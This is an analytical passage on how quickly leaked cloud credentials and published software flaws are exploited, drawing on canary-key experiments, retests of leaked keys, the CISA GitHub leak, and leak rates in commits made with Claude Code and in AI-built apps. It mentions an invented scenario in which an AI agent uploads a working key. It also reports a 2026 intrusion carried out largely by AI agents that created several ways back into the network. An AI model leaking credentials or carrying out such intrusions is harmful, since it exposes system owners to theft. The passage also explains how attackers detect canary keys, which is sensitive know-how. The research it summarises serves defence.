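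Codatus has a commercial interest in alarming results, because it is developing a product that warns of changes to repository settings. The author disclosed this when a reader complained that the post was an advertisement. The finding about the 60-second group makes the experiment somewhat more credible, since a seller of fast warnings would presumably prefer to find that every second matters.

### Faster attacks on GitHub, and what thieves do with a working key

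The best-known time is shorter and comes from an earlier experiment, in which researchers at the technology website Comparitech published AWS keys in public GitHub repositories in 2020. Somebody began to abuse one of the keys after a minute. *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports that the first attacker requested lists of the account's machines, users and permissions, and finished less than four minutes after the leak.

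The researchers then leaked a second key. Within a minute, AWS received more than 1,000 requests to start new virtual machines, always of the largest type. The key had mainly read permissions, so most or all of these requests probably failed. The attacker evidently hadn't checked the permissions first. If the key had allowed starting machines, the owner would have begun to incur charges before they could have read an email about it.

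The five-minute delay on GitHub's feed of all public activity does not rule out an attack within one minute. That feed is the most convenient way to watch GitHub for new uploads, but GitHub's 2018 notice applied only to it, and the other event feeds stayed immediate. An attacker can also use GitHub's search function, as Meli and colleagues did, or repeatedly request a list of public repositories.

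Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* gives the fullest account of a theft. The researchers were following an operation they named EleKtra-Leak, which searched GitHub for AWS keys and used them to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency that is hard to trace. They put a key in a copy of a random public repository and immediately deleted it from the file, leaving it only in the repository's history, but the attackers still found it.

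Unit 42 says that the attackers used the key within five minutes, which can be roughly checked against its log. AWS detected the leak within two minutes and restricted the key, and the attackers sent their first request 3 minutes and 53 seconds after that. The first use therefore came about four to six minutes after the leak, close to the times that Codatus recorded three years later.

The researchers had to remove AWS's restrictions from the key to watch the rest of the attack. The attackers' program then worked through one AWS region after another, sending more than 400 requests in seven minutes. It looked up what the account could run, created firewall groups, and started several large machines in each region for mining. According to Unit 42, the mining would have failed with the restrictions in place, so the experiment shows how fast such a program works but not how much the average leak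 on GitHub costs.

Attackers have since begun using stolen accounts to run AI models at the owner's expense. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which the security company Entro posted working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Outsiders first tried the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case. One visitor checked how much the account was spending, probably to judge its value. Another checked nine times which AI models the account could use. The attackers then tried hundreds of times to run the models, but Entro had blocked this in advance.

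Entro saw no GetCallerIdentity requests. Cabra suggests that thieves avoid the request because defenders have learned to look for it. Some thieves may avoid it, but not all do, since it made up nearly all of the traffic that Codatus recorded about a year later. An owner who sets an alarm only for GetCallerIdentity would catch the busiest collectors but miss the visitors that Entro saw.

These experiments don't show how often a first use leads to real harm. In the Codatus experiment, somebody explored the account behind only two of the keys, but with Comparitech's second key, somebody tried almost immediately to start a huge number of machines. A collector who only tests a key could also pass it on to someone who uses it weeks after the experiment has ended. An owner would be wrong to assume that a lone GetCallerIdentity request is harmless, even though many are.

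### From reading a key to using it

The time to first use includes the delay before somebody finds the key and the delay between finding it and trying it. Most leak experiments can't separate the two, because the researcher doesn't know when an outsider first read the file.

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) separates them. Over five days in May 2026, the researchers ran a decoy server that looked like part of an AI application. The server held canary keys in files named .env, where many applications store their passwords and keys. Because the researchers owned the server, its log recorded each time a visitor read a key.

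In six cases, attackers first used the key between about 30 and 105 seconds after reading it. In a seventh it took 37 minutes, perhaps because the attacker's system queued keys and tested them in batches. The earliest case shows how automated the attacks were. One machine found the key by trying 1,139 file names in 19 seconds. Less than a minute after the key was read, a second machine running different software was already using it.

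Three machines in Microsoft's cloud used keys from the decoy server without having visited it, so another party must have passed the keys to them. They were still trying one key at least 17 hours after CyberDesserts had shut the server down. Taking a server offline, like making an exposed repository private again, does not stop attackers from trying keys that have already been copied.

The 90 seconds reported in CyberDesserts leaves out the time before a visitor finds the server, so it understates the time from exposure to compromise. On a newly opened server, that wait could be minutes or days. But because the key is used about a minute after it is read, nearly all of the time a reviewer has comes before the key is found.

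This helps explain an odd result about rotation, which means replacing keys at regular intervals so that a stolen one soon stops working. Clutch Security (2024), a company that protects programs' credentials, leaked keys, replaced them every hour, and leaked the replacements as well. Attackers compromised them at the same rate as before. Clutch concluded that attackers act before even an aggressive rotation schedule replaces the keys.

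The result follows almost directly from the short gap. Suppose a collector visits the page at a random moment, copies the current key and tries it 90 seconds later. The attempt fails only if the hourly replacement happens to fall within those 90 seconds, and the chance of that is

1.5 / 60 = 2.5%.

Hourly rotation would therefore stop one attempt in forty, too few for an experiment of ordinary size to distinguish from none. This holds even on a site that collectors visit only once a week, because they would find an unexpired key on every visit. Rotation would stop more attempts by a slow system like the one in the seventh case, where the key would expire before its first use about 62% of the time (37/60).

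But Clutch tested rotation with replacement keys that were also leaked, which makes rotation useless. If an owner replaces a leaked key and keeps the new one private, the thief's copy stops working. On GitHub, an hourly replacement would usually come too late to prevent the first use, but it would limit the thief to less than an hour. Owners do sometimes leak the replacement as well. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* reports that developers put secrets back into 5.9% of the repositories it examined, sometimes more than once. An agent that writes each new key into the same public file would also make rotation useless.

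### Leaks on other platforms

The times so far come mostly from GitHub. In 2026, Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, placed a canary key in a public repository on GitHub and on each of its two main rivals, GitLab and Bitbucket. In the first hour, the GitHub key was used 43 times and the GitLab key twice. The Bitbucket key was not used in 48 hours.

The consulting firm Cybenari tried a wider range of places, leaving one canary key in each. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the fastest times. Somebody used the key on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, in less than 60 seconds. It took 119 seconds on PyPI, the Python equivalent, and 127 on GitHub. On Docker Hub, a public library of container images, it took 6.9 days. prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, the experimenter's own account, adds that nobody used the keys on GitLab, Bitbucket or JSFiddle,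 a site for trying out web code.

Clutch also leaked keys on many sites. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that attackers tried them within minutes on some sites, within hours on others, and after one to five days on most of the rest. Dyjak, a Polish security researcher, compared GitHub with GitLab in 2020, according to The Daily Swig's *Do you want to know a secret?*. Another key was on GitLab for a week without anyone trying it, according to ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024).

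| Place of the leak | First use | No use |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub repository | Comparitech: 1 min; Cybenari: 127 s; Unit 42: within 5 min; Codatus: 6 min at the earliest; Dyjak: 11 min; Clutch: minutes | Codatus: at least 33 of 75 keys |
| GitLab repository | Truffle Security: within an hour; Dyjak: 62 min; Clutch: 1 to 5 days | Cybenari; ramimac.me: a week |
| Bitbucket repository | | Cybenari; Truffle Security: 48 hours |
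| npm package | Cybenari: under 60 s | Clutch |
| PyPI package | Cybenari: 119 s; Clutch: hours | |
| Docker Hub image | Clutch: minutes; Cybenari: 6.9 days | |
| Pastebin | Cybenari: 50 min; Clutch: hours | Cybenari: page with a weak password |
| Website | Cybenari: 47 hours; Pack: 3 days | |
| JSFiddle | Clutch: 1 to 5 days | Cybenari |
| Reddit, Stack Overflow, Quora | Clutch: 1 to 5 days | |

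Small details of a leak can matter as much as the site. Cybenari first put its website key in a file that it mentioned only in the instructions for search engines, and nobody took it. Attackers began using the key after Cybenari moved the file to the website's main folder. Unit 42 at first leaked keys in Base64, a common way of rewriting data as plain characters, and attackers didn't notice them. Dyjak leaked a key for the messaging service Slack alongside the AWS key on both GitHub and GitLab, and nobody used the Slack key. All the times in the table are for AWS keys, so they may not hold for other kinds.

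### Why the results clash

The npm results probably conflict because Cybenari's packages contained programs with the key built in, so anyone who ran a package could set off the alarm without looking for secrets. The experimenter believes that several legitimate services automatically download and run every new package, and regrets not accounting for them. If Clutch's package only contained a key as text, these services would have run it without using the key. Not all of the early uses were innocent, since one address sent repeated requests with keys from both npm and PyPI. But the 60 seconds may well be the response time of an automatic testing service, so it shouldn't be quoted as the time a thief needs.

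Chance explains part of the rest. Most of these experiments leaked a single key in each place, and single waiting times vary enormously. Suppose that uses arrive at random moments but at the same average rate in two experiments. The probability that one first use takes at least r times as long as the other is then

P = 2 / (1 + r).

For a factor of ten, this gives 2/11, so two identical experiments would differ at least tenfold about 18% of the time. Among half a dozen experiments, the slowest would usually take more than ten times as long as the fastest. Chance alone could therefore explain the range on GitHub, from Comparitech's 1 minute to Dyjak's 11, and the difference between Cybenari's 47 hours and Pack's three days for a website.

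The results for Docker Hub differ widely. If "minutes" in Clutch's results means ten minutes, Cybenari's key lasted about 1,000 times as long, even though its image had an enticing name, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.2%. Nobody downloaded Orca's image on Docker Hub. One guess is that a collector was watching Docker Hub during Clutch's experiment but not during the other two. Neither Clutch's figure nor Cybenari's is a reliable basis for planning.

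GitLab lies somewhere in between. A wait of at least a week is about 160 times as long as Dyjak's 62 minutes, and two identical experiments would differ that much by chance a little more than 1% of the time. The chance is somewhat higher here because these are the longest and shortest waits from five experiments. Still, attackers have probably watched GitLab more closely at some times than at others.

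Thieves who recognise canary keys could also distort the results. *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* (Ayrey, 2024) explains that an AWS key's identifier encodes the number of the account it belongs to, and that the free Canarytokens service creates its keys in only a few accounts. Anyone with a list of those accounts can spot a canary key without sending a request to AWS. TruffleHog has included such a list since February 2024.

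Attackers can sometimes recognize experiments that use working keys, too. Unit 42 found that the EleKtra-Leak attackers ignored AWS accounts that leaked keys too often, so the researchers had to create new accounts at random. Experiments with either kind of key therefore tend to miss the most careful thieves, and the real time to first use could be shorter than the published time.

Careful thieves might avoid canary keys everywhere, but that doesn't explain the differences between platforms. Truffle Security used the same kind of canary key on all three sites, and visitors on GitHub tried it 43 times, so less careful thieves were more active there. The key that nobody tried on GitLab for a week in 2024 was a working one, which AWS recognised and restricted after the experimenter turned on GitLab's detection of leaked secrets.

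The year of the experiment explains little of the variation in how quickly leaked keys were used. The fastest and slowest individual times on GitHub both come from 2020. The earliest use in 2026, at 6 minutes, falls between them, as do most results from the years between. On GitLab, the first use came after an hour in 2020, after days or not at all in 2024, and within an hour in two cases in 2026. These experiments are too small to show whether attackers are getting faster.

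A more convincing cause is how easily a program can find new targets, as with Orca's storage buckets. Truffle Security points out that a scanner can check GitHub's feed every few minutes. On GitLab, a program can sort projects by latest activity, which takes more work. Bitbucket doesn't offer this sorting, although a program can look for newly created repositories. Truffle Security's experiment recorded the most use on GitHub (43), followed by GitLab (2) and Bitbucket (0). GitLab's Taylor McCaslin told The Daily Swig that the company also takes steps to hinder automated searches for secrets.

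Popularity is another possible explanation, since attackers have more to gain from watching the site where most developers keep their code. Its effect is hard to separate from the feed's with only three sites, because the most popular one also has the best feed. But Clutch's results suggest that popularity alone doesn't explain the speed of attacks. Its keys in GitHub repositories were first used within minutes, while those in public Gists, which are short pieces of text shared on the same site, were first used after one to five days.

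The number of times a leaked key is used varies much more between experiments than the time to its first use. On GitHub, Truffle Security's single key was used 43 times in an hour, while the keys that outsiders found in the Codatus experiment were used only three or four times each, over a much longer time. Codatus made old repositories public instead of uploading new commits, and some scanners may watch only for commits. Its 75 keys might also have looked suspicious if many of them came from the same AWS account.

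Where a key is leaked therefore matters more than any single headline time. Truffle Security's *Introducing Forager* adds to the GitHub results in the table, reporting that somebody tried a key 10 minutes after it was leaked in a repository with no followers. In all these experiments, the earliest use on GitHub came within about 15 minutes, despite differences in year, researcher and type of key. If the agent in the invented story had uploaded a working key to GitHub at 14:02 on Tuesday, even Dyjak's 11 minutes would put the first use at 14:13, more than nineteen hours before the engineer finished the repair at 09:45 on Wednesday. If the agent had uploaded it to Bitbucket, the engineer might well have been in time, because neither Bitbucket experiment recorded any use. However, that result is weak support for a security policy, because a single new collector could change it overnight.

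## Records of real leaks and intrusions

Owners of real keys often don't know that a key has leaked, and some who do know leave it working, whereas a researcher who leaks a decoy key can end the exposure at any time. Records of real systems show how long real exposures last and give a rough idea of how much an intruder can do before a person steps in.

### How long leaked keys keep working

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched a September 2025 crawl of the front pages of about ten million websites for keys that any visitor's browser would download. They then tested each key with the service it belonged to, and confirmed 1,748 working keys to 14 services, including AWS, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. Older crawls of the same pages showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average. The longest exposure was five years, as far back as the search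 went.

A reviewer reading the source code would have missed many of these keys. JavaScript files, which run in a visitor's browser, accounted for 84% of the exposures. Of those, 62% were in bundles, which a build tool assembles from many source files. Some owners explained that their source code contained only the name of a private setting, and that the build tool had replaced the name with the setting's value, which was the key.

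The team then warned the owners of 1,727 websites by email. Within two weeks, the number of keys visible on the sites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. But the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. (The starting totals differ, probably because some services blocked the team's checks.) Many owners had evidently deleted the key from the page without revoking it. By day 172 only 660 keys still worked, but the number visible had risen to 1,019. Demir and colleagues think owners had accidentally exposed keys again.

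The warnings helped, since only about 10% of keys a month had disappeared from the pages without them. Part of the delay was due to ignorance, as 39 of the 53 owners who acknowledged a warning had not known about the exposure. But in about 14 replies, the owner said they had known. Some owners considered their keys safe to publish, and several of them were wrong about what the keys allowed. One had disguised a key so that scanning tools would not report it.

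Other researchers have retested keys that worked when they first found them. In *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*, Ayrey describes following 10,000 secrets from public GitHub repositories for a month. Truffle Security found 22,000 secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, warned users and service providers, and checked the secrets again six months later. GitGuardian has twice retested secrets that were valid in 2022. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) covers 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared publicly since August 2022.

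| Keys retested | Time since first check | Still working |
|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues: websites, after a warning | 14 days | 74% |
| Demir and colleagues: the same websites | 172 days | 56% |
| Ayrey: public GitHub repositories | 31 days | 74% |
| Truffle Security: GitLab and Bitbucket | 6 months | 80.9% |
| GitGuardian: secrets valid in 2022 | Until January 2025 | Nearly 70% |
| GitGuardian: the same secrets | Until January 2026 | Over 64% |
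| Truffle Security: AWS keys | Up to 4 years | 88% |

Ayrey adds that owners who revoked a key almost always did so within three days. GitGuardian's set shrank by only about six percentage points in all of 2025. Owners who haven't acted within a few days seem unlikely to act for years unless someone warns them. An average review latency would describe these owners poorly, because some act within days and most never act.

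On GitLab and Bitbucket, 63.7% of developers had not tried to fix the leak. Another 33% had overwritten the file, 2.3% had deleted or hidden the repository, and 0.9% had rewritten its history, none of which revokes a key. These shares add up to 99.9%, which suggests that they cover only repositories whose secrets still worked and leave out owners who had revoked their keys. If each repository held one secret, the share of all owners who did nothing would be closer to half (0.809 × 0.637 ≈ 52%).

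The 88% for AWS keys is less informative than it looks, because the keys had surfaced anywhere from a few days to four years before the retest. The largest source was Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, where many datasets are copies of public code. A key found in such a copy must already have stayed valid from the original upload until the scan. The test for a working key, GetCallerIdentity, was also easy to pass because it needs no permissions. Keys that AWS had already restricted could still pass it, and these made up 12% of the working keys that belonged to individual users.

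### The CISA leak

On 13 November 2025, a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises other organisations on avoiding such mistakes, created a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA". According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), it exposed administrator credentials for three accounts on GovCloud, AWS's separate cloud for government work, and passwords for dozens of internal systems. The contractor had switched off GitHub's default block on publishing secrets. CISA later said the contractor had copied the files to create cloud infrastructure "autonomously", but didn't say whether this involved an AI agent.

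The repository stayed public for six months. GitGuardian's *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours* (2026) reports that by 13 May 2026 the company had sent nine automated emails to the person who made the commits. In July, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) described these emails as alerts that CISA had ignored, but the agency itself may never have seen them. On 14 May GitGuardian reported the leak through an official portal and received only an automatic reply. It reached CISA directly the next day, after asking the journalist Brian Krebs for help, and the repository went offline within hours.

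Revoking the keys took much longer. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant who tested the AWS keys, found that they still worked for 48 hours after the repository went offline. On 20 May, Ayrey's company found a working key that could change the settings of every repository in CISA's GitHub organisation. CISA revoked it within a day of that test, but KrebsOnSecurity reported on 22 May that the agency was still replacing other credentials.

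Ayrey counts more than ten different replacement procedures, involving at least six suppliers. CISA blames the delay on the complexity of its systems and their connections with partners. It also had no written plan for a leak on GitHub and had to write one during the response. Even if someone at CISA had noticed the first AWS key within a minute, the key would have stayed usable for two days if CISA had revoked it at the same pace. In the experiments, keys exposed on GitHub were first used within about 15 minutes.

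It is less clear whether the leak did any harm. CISA concluded from its logs that nobody had used the credentials outside its own environments and that no customer or mission data had been exposed. But Caturegli had confirmed that the keys gave access to three GovCloud accounts, and Ayrey's company had logged in with the GitHub key. CISA may have meant only malicious use, or use against other organisations' systems. The only public evidence that no attacker got in is CISA's interpretation of its own logs.

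Truffle Security dates the worst secrets to late April, so they were exposed for about three weeks before the takedown, not six months. Three weeks is still a very long time for keys on GitHub to go without a thief using them, if CISA is right that none did.

### Used within minutes, valid for years

An attacker can use a leaked key soon after it is exposed, and the key can still work long afterward. Using a key doesn't disable it, and a thief who wants to come back has good reason to leave it working. This doesn't explain why the early uses so rarely lead to a theft that the owner notices.

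Survivor bias explains the most extreme ages. Suppose 100 keys leak every month, and owners revoke 90 of them after three days and never revoke the other ten. After five years, a scanner would find about 600 neglected keys and only about nine (90 × 3/30) that were about to be revoked. Almost all the working keys would be neglected ones, even though owners had revoked 90% of leaked keys after three days.

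Because of survivor bias, Truffle Security's median working key, created five years earlier, is a poor guide to a typical leak. So is the 12-month figure from Demir's study, which looked back only at keys that still worked. But survivor bias can't explain why 74% of Ayrey's secrets were still valid after a month, because that study followed its secrets forward in time and counted those that owners revoked.

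Many early uses are only tests, as nearly all were in the Codatus experiment. Truffle Security's scanners alone have tested 64,024 working AWS keys. Dozens of parties may therefore test a key in its first hour without any of them returning to steal something. Some thieves probably give up when they find that AWS has restricted a key. Truffle Security found 112 working keys with a restriction that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had ignored AWS's warning for about three years.

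Another explanation is that the accounts are worth little to their owners. Truffle Security could read the July 2026 bill for 1,059 of the accounts, and the median was three cents, which gives an owner little reason to check. A thief can still use an empty account to rent machines at the owner's expense, as the attackers in the Comparitech and Unit 42 experiments tried to do.

The low bills are better evidence about theft. Mining cryptocurrency would have raised them, so at least half of the accounts had little or no mining that month. However, an unexpectedly high bill also prompts an owner to revoke a key, so accounts that thieves had already exploited would tend to drop out of the sample. This makes theft look rarer than it is.

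Some of the surviving keys were valuable. Truffle Security could link only 817 of the 9,308 working keys to a business, but 768 of those gave full control of the company's AWS account. Demir and colleagues found keys belonging to a bank that regulators class as critical to the global financial system. They also found a GitHub key with administrator access to all of one company's infrastructure as code.

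Perhaps nobody was looking where these keys were. That explanation fits Bitbucket, where nobody used the canary keys, but a key is likely to go unfound for long only where people rarely look. If visitors arrive at random and the average wait is three days, the chance that a key goes unfound for a year is e^(−365/3), effectively zero. If the average wait is a year, the chance is e^(−1), or about 37%.

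Some website keys probably went unfound, though most old keys on GitHub were probably found. The two website experiments had waits of about two and three days, which would rule out long survival for keys that are as easy to find, but they used keys in easily readable files. In Demir's study, only about 5% of the exposures were in the page that a site first sends to the browser, and a collector that reads only that page would miss the rest.

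Quiet abuse is the most worrying explanation and the hardest to measure. A thief who copies data adds little to the bill, and a researcher who retests keys from outside can't see who else has used them. Only the owner could detect such abuse, by checking the logs. CISA found no misuse, and neither did a drone firmware developer whom Demir and colleagues had warned. But these are only two cases, and both owners had reason to hope they would find none.

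Leaked keys most likely stay valid because most owners don't pay attention and most visitors test a key without stealing anything. Some keys also last because they leaked in places nobody watches, and some must have been used in thefts that nobody has noticed. A key that is used within minutes of leaking therefore won't necessarily cause harm that quickly, and revoking it late is still worthwhile. But a year without visible abuse is weak evidence that a key is safe, because a collector may keep a copy and a thief may find a use for it later.

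### When attacks on published flaws begin

Attackers can also get in through flaws in the software. An agent that sets up a server chooses which version to install, so it can expose a flaw even if it configures everything correctly. Most flaws that become public receive a CVE identifier, an entry in a shared international register. The security company VulnCheck lists the flaws that attackers are known to have used and compares the date of the first known attack on each with the date its CVE entry appeared.

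Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counts 495 flaws that joined the list in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23.43% of them on or before the day of publication. The median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the full breakdown:

| Time from publication to first known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
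|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13.2%) | 37 (7.5%) |
| Over 4 years | 111 (12.6%) | 55 (11.1%) |

The median fell mainly because the 2026 list contains fewer flaws that had been public for years before the first known attack. That could reflect changes in what attackers do or in what researchers detect. The share of flaws attacked within a month hardly changed, at 38.0% in 2025 and 38.6% in 2026, so the lower median does not by itself show that attackers became faster.

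All these percentages leave out flaws that nobody is known to have attacked. The often-quoted figure of 32% comes from Garrity (2025), in *State of Exploitation 1H 2025*, where it refers to 432 exploited flaws. It does not mean that attackers use a third of all new flaws on the day they become public. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added only 1.4 flaws to its list for every 100 new CVE entries. Multiplying the two shares gives

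0.014 × 0.2343 ≈ 0.33%,

so attackers are known to have used about one new flaw in 300 by the day of publication.

The 1.4% is only a rough guide, because many of the flaws on the list received their CVE entries in earlier years and attackers may yet use more of the recent ones. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not divide the two counts, partly because the number of entries has grown as more organisations gained the right to issue them. But VulnCheck (2026) followed only the 2025 entries and found a similar share, with attackers having used about 1% of them by the end of that year.

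The starting date is also uncertain. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that the timing of disclosure is more complicated than the date of the CVE entry suggests. If a supplier announced a flaw before its CVE entry appeared, an attack counted as "before publication" may have come after defenders could have known about the flaw.

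*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident response company Mandiant, estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that the average attack began a week before a patch was available. Google's figure for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The mean can be minus seven days even if many attacks start after the patch. For example, if attackers first used nine flaws three days after their patches and a tenth flaw 97 days before its patch, the mean would be (9 × 3 − 97) / 10 = −7 days. VulnCheck's median of 80 days is less sensitive to such extremes, and VulnCheck's list includes many old flaws. Kutscher's summary also reports that 32% of intrusions began with an exploited flaw. This figure is easily confused with Garrity's 32%, but it doesn't measure timing.

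The security company Rapid7 reports faster attacks for the third quarter of 2026. Attackers exploited high-severity flaws in three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*), and 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). These numbers also describe flaws that attackers used. The 71% within a week is well above VulnCheck's 39% within a month, probably because the two companies count different flaws.

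More than 100 CVE entries for OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records, appeared in November 2026. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that VulnCheck put decoys running the program online, and that attackers began using five of the flaws within 24 hours of their entries appearing on 8 November. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded attacks on six of the new flaws in total. An administrator who waited a week to install the patches would have fixed five flaws after attacks on them had begun, but the decoys recorded no attacks on the large majority of the flaws.

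When an agent installs outdated software, the delay between a flaw's publication and the first attacks no longer offers any protection. Zero Day Clock's chart of attacks on decoys in the first week of September 2026 includes flaws with identifiers from 2017, 2018 and 2019. Attackers already have working programs for these flaws, so the owner of a newly exposed server has only until a scanner finds it to respond.

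### How fast an intruder moves after entry

If a reviewer is too late to prevent a break-in, how much can still be saved depends on how fast the intruder moves. One figure in Mandiant's records suggests that the reviewer could save almost nothing, while another suggests that they could save quite a lot.

Some criminals break in and then pass the access to another group, which may steal data or encrypt files for ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Defenders who see a minor alert typically no longer have the working day they had in 2022 before the more dangerous group arrives.

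After the 22 seconds, the second group still has to explore the network and find something worth taking, so serious damage takes longer. The figure also covers only intrusions that began with an earlier compromise by someone else, which made up 10% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated and 30% of the ransomware cases.

The second figure is the dwell time, the period from the break-in until the victim learns of it. Its median rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans who take IT jobs under false pretences, two groups with a median of 122 days. So intruders who move fast at the start can still go unnoticed for weeks. In such cases, a person who reviews the changes a day later is still early, provided the review reveals the intrusion.

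Mandiant's figures come from organisations that called in investigators, so they probably leave out many small break-ins that owners handled alone or never found. They also mostly describe human intruders. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and Townsend reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026.

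Intrusions may become faster as that share grows. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a case from September 2026 in which an intruder set the goals and left most of the work in a company's network to AI agents. The intrusion took less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that several teams of human specialists would have needed about two weeks to have the same effect.

That is at least 34 times faster in elapsed time (336 hours against 10), but only about eight times faster if the human teams worked ten eight-hour days. The difference matters to a defender because part of the agents' advantage is that they don't stop at night. The comparison rests on Unit 42's own estimate, and the company sells protection against such attacks. Even at the smaller ratio, agents would do a human team's 40-hour week of work in five hours.

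In the invented story, the engineer finished the repair about seventeen and a half hours after the intruder logged in. An intruder who needed two weeks would have used about 5% of that time by then, but one working at the pace of the September case would have finished more than seven hours earlier.

Unit 42 doesn't say when the agents reached each stage, so it is unclear how much damage a person could have prevented by stepping in after one hour or after five. A rule protecting the company's infrastructure code blocked one of the agents' attempts, but by the end they had created several separate ways to get back in. To remove the intruder the next morning, the company would have had to close the original opening and also find and revoke every other kind of access.

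## How often AI-assisted changes open an exposure

How much attack speed matters for AI agents depends on how often agents' changes create exposures, and whether that happens more often than with people's changes. Researchers have studied this in public code, finished applications, and tests where models write infrastructure code.

### Keys in commits written with Claude Code

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the best-known comparison, reports that 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. The company scanned 1.94 billion public GitHub commits from 2025.

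GitGuardian identified these commits by a line in the commit message naming Claude as a co-author. The line shows that a person used the agent, but not which of them put the key in the file. Commits without the line count as human, so the human rate includes an unknown amount of AI-assisted work.

In August, Claude Code's commits contained 31 secrets per 1,000, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December, that had fallen to 13 per 1,000, roughly the human rate.

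These monthly figures don't fit the yearly one. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, but 3.2% is 32 per 1,000 and the peak was 31. The low December rate makes the mismatch larger. According to GitGuardian, Claude Code's commits were 0.4% of the total, or about 7.8 million, and 2.16 million of them came in December. For the whole year to average 32 secrets per 1,000, the other eleven months would have had to average

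(7.8 × 32 − 2.16 × 13) / (7.8 − 2.16) ≈ 39 per 1,000.

GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference, but it may have calculated the two sets of figures differently. The 1.5% seems to be secrets divided by commits (28.65 million / 1.94 billion ≈ 1.48%), so a commit with ten keys would count ten times. The monthly figures are probably the better guide, because they compare Claude Code with human-only commits and show how the gap changed. The yearly ratio has nevertheless spread more widely. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) applies it to AI assistants in general, although GitGuardian calculated it only for Claude Code.

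Even the August gap doesn't show that the agent caused the leaks, because Claude Code's commits were also longer. From April onward, they had about twice as many lines as human ones, and a longer commit has more places where a key could appear. Per line of code, the difference at the peak was only about 20% (2.4 / 2).

Claude Code users may also have differed from other developers. GitGuardian reports that 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year, but it doesn't say how many Claude Code users were beginners. If beginners leak more keys and are more likely to use Claude Code, commits made with it would contain more keys even if the agent never wrote one.

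The kind of project may also matter, because programs that call AI services need keys, and GitHub's automatic block is more likely to miss keys from newer AI companies. GitGuardian adds that popular setup guides for MCP, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, often recommend putting keys directly into configuration files. Someone who followed such a guide without using AI would leak the same key.

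The causes of the later improvement are just as uncertain. GitGuardian links it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. But the rate seems to have started falling before then, and the number of Claude Code commits was growing so quickly that a change in who was using the tool could also have lowered the average.

Even at the human rate of 13 per 1,000 commits, Claude Code's commits in December alone contained about 28,000 leaked secrets.

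### Applications built with AI tools

Some tools build and publish a whole web application from a plain-language description, so the person who asked for it may never read the code. In *Methodology*, the security company Escape describes how it examined more than 5,600 public applications built this way, most of them with a tool called Lovable. It found over 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers.

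A typical fault involved Supabase, a service that hosts Postgres databases. Lovable's applications often send each visitor's browser a token for querying the database directly, so the database needs rules about which rows each user may see. If the rules are missing or wrong, any visitor can read other people's data. Lovable can help write the rules, but its users have to check them, and many have little experience of security.

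If each case of exposed personal data came from a different application, about 3% of the applications Escape scanned were affected (175 / 5,600). The true share is probably higher, because the scanner avoided anything that might disrupt the applications and could have missed deeper faults. However, Escape found many of them through launch directories and Reddit, so they may not represent other applications.

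Escape had no comparison group of applications written by people. The nearest substitute is the search by Demir and colleagues, who found about one working key for every 5,700 websites, while Escape found about one secret for every 14 applications. Most of that 400-fold difference is probably because Demir and colleagues counted only working keys on front pages, whereas Escape searched whole applications for many kinds of secret.

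A larger scan by the security company RedAccess produced a much lower rate. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that over 5,000 applications built with tools such as Lovable, Replit and Base44 exposed sensitive data. Martin Cid Magazine's *A scan of 380000 vibe coded apps found thousands with no authentication* gives the number scanned as 380,000, which would put the share at about 1.3%.

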